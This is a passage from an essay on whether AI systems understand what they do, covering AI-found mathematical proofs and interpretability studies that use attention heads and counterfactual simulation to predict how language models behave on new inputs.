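A proof that merely looks right is also hard to get accepted, because every step has to follow from the ones before, and other mathematicians or a proof-checking program can check whether it does. A correct proof is therefore much better evidence of understanding than a conversation that impresses a judge.

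But a correct proof doesn't show how the system found it. The system might have seen why the statement had to be true, or it might have tried many combinations of known techniques until one worked. It couldn't have searched blindly, because if a proof had 1,000 steps with only two options at each, there would be about 10³⁰¹ sequences to try. Something must have guided the search, but that could have been a grasp of the whole problem or a large collection of partial rules, such as the ones some language models use for arithmetic.

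Records of the search would be better evidence, because a system's failed attempts might show whether it learned from its mistakes or simply kept trying. One could also ask the system to explain the main idea, remove an assumption and say where the proof breaks down, or adapt the proof to a related problem. These are close to the abilities on Hills's list, and producing a proof doesn't guarantee them. Likewise, a researcher who submits a correct proof written by an AI system may not understand it.

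In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks. This is compatible with the proofs, because a proof can be new even if every idea in it is old. Human mathematicians often combine existing techniques too. Mathematics also has an exact test of success, so a system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. Many research tasks have no such test, so a model has to evaluate its own attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* had already argued that reasoning models do best where their training covers the subject and a program can check the answers.

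A functional theorist can credit the systems that found these proofs with a remarkable ability to solve well-defined mathematical problems. Whether the systems also have a researcher's understanding of mathematics depends on abilities that finding a proof doesn't test, such as choosing a problem worth solving and recognising which part of the solution matters.

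## Whether inner mechanisms predict behaviour on new cases

Nobody can test a system on every case it might meet, so researchers would like to use its inner mechanisms to predict how it will do on the rest. That hope rests on the assumption that a model will succeed on new cases of a task if and only if it has learned a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as common.

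Half of this assumption is that a model needs a correct algorithm to succeed. If "success" means right answers in every possible case, this is true but almost trivial, because a complete look-up table would count as a correct algorithm. If it means a good score on some set of new cases, this is false. One network moved every new object correctly by shifting whole rows and columns of pixels, without having learned to pick out an object. Even when a model has a correct algorithm, we can't tell from its success which one it uses, as the clock and pizza networks show.

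A model with a correct algorithm can still fail. The taxi model had an accurate map of Manhattan but made impossible turns because it lost track of its position. Language models also run several mechanisms in parallel, so a faulty one can override a sound one.

These examples don't rule out the more modest, testable claim that what researchers find inside a model improves their predictions of how it will behave in cases they haven't tried.

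### Counting parentheses or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on small networks that accept or reject strings of parentheses. (This is Victoria Li, not the Kenneth Li who trained Othello-GPT.) Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are:

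- counting: o(n) = c(n)
- nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(())` | accept | accept | training |
| `()((` | reject | reject | training |
| `)(` | accept | reject | test only |

The researchers kept 1,000 strings of the last kind for the test. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects them all, while one that only counts accepts them all.

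They trained 270 transformers, the type of network that LLMs use, with one to three layers each. The networks also differed in their number of components, their random starting values, the order of their training examples and the strength of weight decay. Every network got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but their scores on the test strings varied enormously. Changing only the starting values or the order of the examples sometimes changed a network's test score by more than 90 percentage points.

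When the researchers grouped the networks by their answers, one cluster followed a counting rule. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every test string. Another cluster came close to the nesting rule, though only three networks followed it perfectly. Li and colleagues conclude that a network either follows a rule completely or not at all. That seems too strong, since the scores of the three-layer networks varied widely.

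The third cluster, which was unexpected, contained 18 networks that accepted a test string if it began with "(" and rejected it if it began with ")". They can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it would have classified only about 75% of them correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a technique that tends to remove unused parts of a network. Many of the one-layer networks that ended up counting also seem to have gone through a stage of relying on the first symbol. Someone who knew exactly how these 18 networks classified familiar strings could still have been wrong about how they would classify ")(".

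### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues studied the networks' attention heads to predict which rule a network would follow. An attention head gives each earlier symbol a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. The networks produced their output at a marker after the last parenthesis, so the researchers looked at the weights there.

In the string "())(", the third symbol breaks the nesting rule because it is the second closing parenthesis after only one opening one. A network that only counts does not need to distinguish such symbols from the others, so the researchers looked for heads whose weights separated the two kinds on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

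These heads were a good sign of nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so a network can apparently do this without one. No one-layer network had such a head, and none learned to nest.

The researchers also checked whether they could learn more by looking inside a network than from its design. They scored each method by its AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. If a method gives two nesting networks scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two others 0.7 and 0.2, it ranks the nesting network higher in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a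 perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information used | Familiar designs | New design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads that track broken nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Design settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If the researchers already knew how similar designs had turned out, they could predict better by ignoring the internals. The internals became useful when the design was new. Even then, general statistics that involve no concept of nesting, such as the size of the largest attention weight, predicted behaviour as well as the heads did, so good prediction didn't depend on the researchers' explanation of the heads.

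### Heads that work against the rule they predict

The heads came in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to symbols that broke the nesting rule. Sign-matching heads did so only when the string's last symbol also broke the rule, and otherwise gave more weight to symbols that obeyed it. The final counts are equal in every test string, so the last symbol never breaks the rule.

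Li and colleagues then used a form of ablation that forces every head to weight all earlier symbols equally. Networks with violation-detecting heads now rejected fewer test strings, as one would expect if those heads helped them to nest. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads had been hindering nesting even though their presence was evidence of it.

For this result, however, the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower the nesting score. They therefore could not have identified from familiar strings alone which heads would interfere on new ones.

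The second experiment used 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" became "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could get this right by moving the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

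Li and colleagues searched 79 models for attention heads that gave the main clause's auxiliary more than a fifth of their attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences, and found them in 59. Of those 59 models, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, which is modestly higher than the rate of about 67% for all 79 models implied by the paper's figures. Disabling the heads made almost no difference to the models' answers on familiar or new sentences.

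The meaning of this pattern is also unclear. In the familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it could be tracking either its clause or its position. The researchers call these heads "main auxiliary-detecting", but "first auxiliary-detecting" would fit equally well on these sentences.

### Predicting which answers are right

Huang and colleagues studied a single model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and tried to predict which of its answers to new prompts were correct. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still uses the mechanism that produced its earlier correct answers.

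One of their tasks is to name the person who appears only once in a prompt like "Then, Maria and Tom were working at the library. Tom decided to give a book to". The answer is Maria. The method works like this:

1. Start with a hypothesis about how the model gets familiar prompts right. Earlier research suggests that it works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then gives the name in that position.
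2. Find the part of the activations that holds this position. To do this, the researchers swap parts of the activations between prompts until they find one whose swap changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts.
3. Run the model on a new prompt, and record its answer and the contents of that part.
4. Insert those contents into runs on several familiar prompts that the model gets right. If it chose the first name on the new prompt, it should now choose the first name on these too.
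5. Measure how reliably it does so. The more reliable the effect, the more likely it is that the answer to the new prompt was right.

If the model got its answer to the new prompt in some other way, the inserted contents probably won't have the expected effect. But if the researchers infer the position from the model's own answer, a model that clearly represented the wrong position and answered accordingly would still pass the check.

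The researchers changed the prompts for each of five tasks in two ways, and the table gives one change per task. AUC-ROC here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence scores, the usual alternative, are based on the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer.

| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | AUC-ROC, best confidence score | AUC-ROC, counterfactual simulation |
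| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether a price is within a range | New currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Give the unrepeated name | Names of Chinese poets | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Name a city's country | Examples all from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hide knowledge of Harry Potter | Request to begin the answer with "Book:" | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

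Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The city task shows that it helped most when the model's accuracy dropped. With prompt examples from Vietnam, accuracy hardly fell, and the best confidence score matched the simulation at 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model made many more mistakes, and only the simulation stayed at 0.93.

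Predictions were much less reliable when they used activations without knowing what those activations do. Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, and it predicted right answers to familiar price questions with an AUC-ROC of 0.96. This fell to 0.63 when the currency symbol was changed, so the probe itself seems to have learned a shortcut.

The new prompts differed from those the researchers had used to find the mechanism, but not necessarily from the model's training data, which surely included prices in pounds. The method also requires a good hypothesis about the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions, which ranged from algebra to international law, the researchers had a good hypothesis only about how the model picks an option. On familiar multiple-choice questions, confidence scores did slightly better than the simulation.

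Huang and colleagues found that parts with a causal role gave the most reliable predictions, while Li and colleagues predicted behaviour from heads with no such role, or even the opposite one. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues had trained many networks and knew how each one behaved, so they could learn which patterns went with which rule. With a single model there is no such record, and knowing what a part does is a better reason to expect it to matter on a new prompt.

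### Olympiad answers that may not survive a change

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to test such predictions on much harder problems. It is named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for AI systems. Competitors submit a program that receives an olympiad problem, a model that answers it correctly and a type of change. The program must predict whether the model's success is fragile, meaning that the model gets most of the changed versions wrong.

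The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and to keep 30 secret for the final test. Mathematicians write the solution to each problem as a short program. In one geometry problem, the program takes the lengths of a triangle's three sides and calculates the answer step by step, so new lengths give a new problem with a known answer. The organisers can also reword a problem, rename its variables, move it to another setting, or add typing errors or irrelevant facts. Some versions lack a necessary premise, and the model has to identify these as unsolvable.

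In the paper's examples of large drops, rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These are selected cases, and every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts at each version. If so, a fall from six correct answers to three could easily be chance.

Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a sample of the data, using a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe of the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy varied by about 7.5 percentage points between parts of the sample, so it may have been little better than guessing. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for later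 that month, but no results seem to be public yet.

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Fields Model Initiative's web page for the competition, the organisers invite people to tell which AI "truly understands the problem" and which is "faking it". They decide which is which by giving the models changed problems and marking the answers. This is a functional standard of understanding, and the competition tests whether people can use a model's internals to predict if it meets that standard. However, a high score doesn't require understanding a mechanism, because the rules also allow methods that use only a model's outputs.

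### Explanations that fit only the familiar data

An explanation of a model's internals, like the model itself, may fit familiar cases for the wrong reason. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. When the model translates "the doctor" into Spanish, one neuron makes it choose the masculine "el". That neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from a profession, or it might respond to men. A sentence about a female doctor could settle this, but no example from the training data can, because every doctor in it is a man and every man is a doctor.

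Lee and colleagues describe a feature linked to a model's refusals that researchers had found in chat-formatted text, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that a component which causes a behaviour on one set of inputs may have almost no effect on another. The circuit researchers find can also change with the threshold they choose for including a component.

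Biderman and colleagues point out that two popular tools produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks, which have random weights and have learned nothing. The tools are sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output. They recommend treating an explanation as a hypothesis and using it to predict when a model will succeed or fail on new kinds of input. This tests explanations out of distribution, just as people test models.

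Ablation can also mislead, because another part of the network may take over from the one disabled. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention in their parentheses networks, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on new strings were often large. They suggest that the networks had backup circuits that took over on familiar strings but were unreliable on new ones.

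Most of the clear results also come from small models or simple tasks. The parentheses networks had at most about 153,000 parameters, and the question models about 19 million. Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder to use on large models, where a single head matters less and nobody knows in advance which rules to look for. Counterfactual simulation has to run a model many times for each prediction, and Huang and colleagues didn't try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required. Biderman and colleagues add that most studies of circuits examine only one model, so the findings may not hold for another model trained in the same way.

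### Wanting the process or only the prediction

Li and colleagues say they want only to predict a network's answers. They call this aim instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting what we observe. They suppose that a network contains a nesting mechanism if that helps them predict its answers, without insisting that it really does. Dennett's approach to beliefs and desires is similar.

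Someone who shares this aim should compare interpretability with sources of information that are easier to obtain. Sometimes those sources are better, as the design settings were for familiar kinds of parentheses network. Internals are most promising when the easier sources fail, as they did for a new design and for the examples from Suriname. Li and colleagues needed many networks whose answers to the new cases they already knew. A hospital choosing one commercial model doesn't have that, so it would need something closer to Huang and colleagues' method, along with access to the model's activations.

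On a mechanistic account, understanding consists in having the right process, so a head whose activity only correlates with nesting doesn't show that a network understands nesting, even if it predicts the network's answers perfectly. The theorist has to find the parts that produce the answers and check that they play the same role on new strings. The violation-detecting heads are a better candidate because disabling them made the networks nest less, but that still doesn't explain how the networks use the information to produce an answer.

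A description of "the process" in the 18 first-symbol networks would need two parts. The networks classified familiar strings almost perfectly by some means the researchers didn't identify, and classified the test strings by their first symbol. A mechanistic theorist could credit them with some understanding of parentheses, but would have to say which strings that understanding covered.
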